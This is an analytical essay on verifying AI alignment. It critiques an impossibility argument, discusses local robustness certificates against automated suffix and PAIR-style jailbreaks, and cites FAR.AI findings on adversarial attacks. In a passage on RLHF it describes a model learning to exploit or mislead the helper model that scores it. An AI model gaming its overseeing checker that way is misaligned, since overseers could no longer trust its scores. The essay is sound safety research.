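Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every model over an open-ended set of inputs. The argument rests on two theorems. The first is that exact verification is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and undecidable (no algorithm always gives the right answer) for models that can run any computer program. The second is that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, so a bad model could behave perfectly on all of them and badly elsewhere.

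The theorem about evidence has a gap. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the model, but the proof assumes the verifier sees only the model's answers to queries. In the paper's example, a classifier outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal notes that queries outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. But a verifier that receives the model can read θ and compare it with 0.05 without making any queries.

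Bound propagation uses the weights in the same way, and one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. In Agarwal's experiment, interval bounds certified a small network over 49% of a continuous square of inputs. They failed over the whole square, guaranteeing an output of only 0.0002 when the property required 0.5. Agarwal takes this failure to confirm the theorem, but interval bounds are often loose, and a better verifier might certify the whole square.

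This network is small enough to check exactly. It has two inputs and 32 ReLUs, each of which bends along one line in the plane of inputs. Thirty-two lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its minimum there lies at a corner, and a computer can check all the corners almost immediately. The property may be false, because the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. If it is false, no sound verifier should certify the whole square.

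The same gap undermines Agarwal's claim that the two obstacles are independent. Agarwal says that the evidence problem would remain even if P = NP. But in that case, a fast algorithm could verify the standard properties of ReLU networks exactly over continuous regions, because it would receive the weights.

A fixed context window, the maximum length of text a model can read, also weakens the argument. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length prompts, which is far too many to test exhaustively but still finite. Agarwal accepts that the undecidability result does not cover deployed models with fixed windows and finite precision, and relies on NP-hardness for them. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case and does not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify.

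The argument about evidence applies to someone who can only query a model, such as an outsider testing a commercial chatbot. Without further assumptions, a finite number of answers cannot establish how the model behaves on every other prompt. Agarwal accepts that sound and fast verification is possible over limited regions, and recommends that every safety claim specify what it does and does not cover. That recommendation is sensible even though the impossibility proof does not hold for verifiers that read the weights.

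### The case for local certificates

A limited region is enough when an application accepts only a limited set of inputs. Suppose a model receives a fixed instruction with fields for year, country and account type. With 100 years, 200 countries and five account types, there are 100,000 possible prompts. A developer can run a classifier on all of them, or use bound propagation if there are more fields. If the software rejects everything else, the certified region contains every input the model can receive. This would no longer hold if the application added a free-text field.

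Local certificates can also make automated attacks harder. A program that searches for suffixes can try many strings against the same request, and the defender learns little about the next attempt from each failure. A certificate rules out all the short suffixes at once, so the attacker has to use a longer suffix or a different method. This may not be much of an obstacle, because language models can also write semantic attacks automatically, as PAIR does when it rewrites requests.

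Another argument comes from safety methods that use one model to train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls the supporting model a helper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a helper scores the main model's answers, and training rewards high scores. The main model can then learn to exploit errors in the scoring. In FAR.AI's subjective ratings, this risk is high, and the risk for tools used only to audit a finished model is low to medium.

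A system that performs well on average can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

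A certificate could prevent a main model from raising its score through small, meaningless edits to an answer. But training can also lead the model to write a completely different answer that misleads the helper, and that answer would be outside the certified region around the original. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about methods that still work when the helper has weaknesses, partly because fewer people were working on them.

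These uses are much narrower than the guarantees that some researchers have proposed for AI systems in the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such guarantees were unlikely in the near term, because a proof applies to a mathematical model and nobody can model a human body or a society precisely enough. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. By one analysis he cited, software accounted for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

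A defender of the proposals replied that Dickson had criticised a more ambitious plan than the advocates had proposed. Proving that no DNA sequence could harm anyone would require impossible simulations. The advocates' examples included a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens and a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These properties are easier to state, although a proof about the synthesiser would still depend on an accurate description of the physical machine.

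Robustness certificates mostly avoid the problem of modelling the world, because they concern a network's calculations on a stated set of inputs. But Dickson's point about checking who is on the other end of the connection still applies. A customer who uses a certified filter over the internet cannot tell from the proof whether the provider is running that filter, with the same weights and threshold, or a later version. The provider would have to let an inspector check the running system and would have to repeat the certification after every update.
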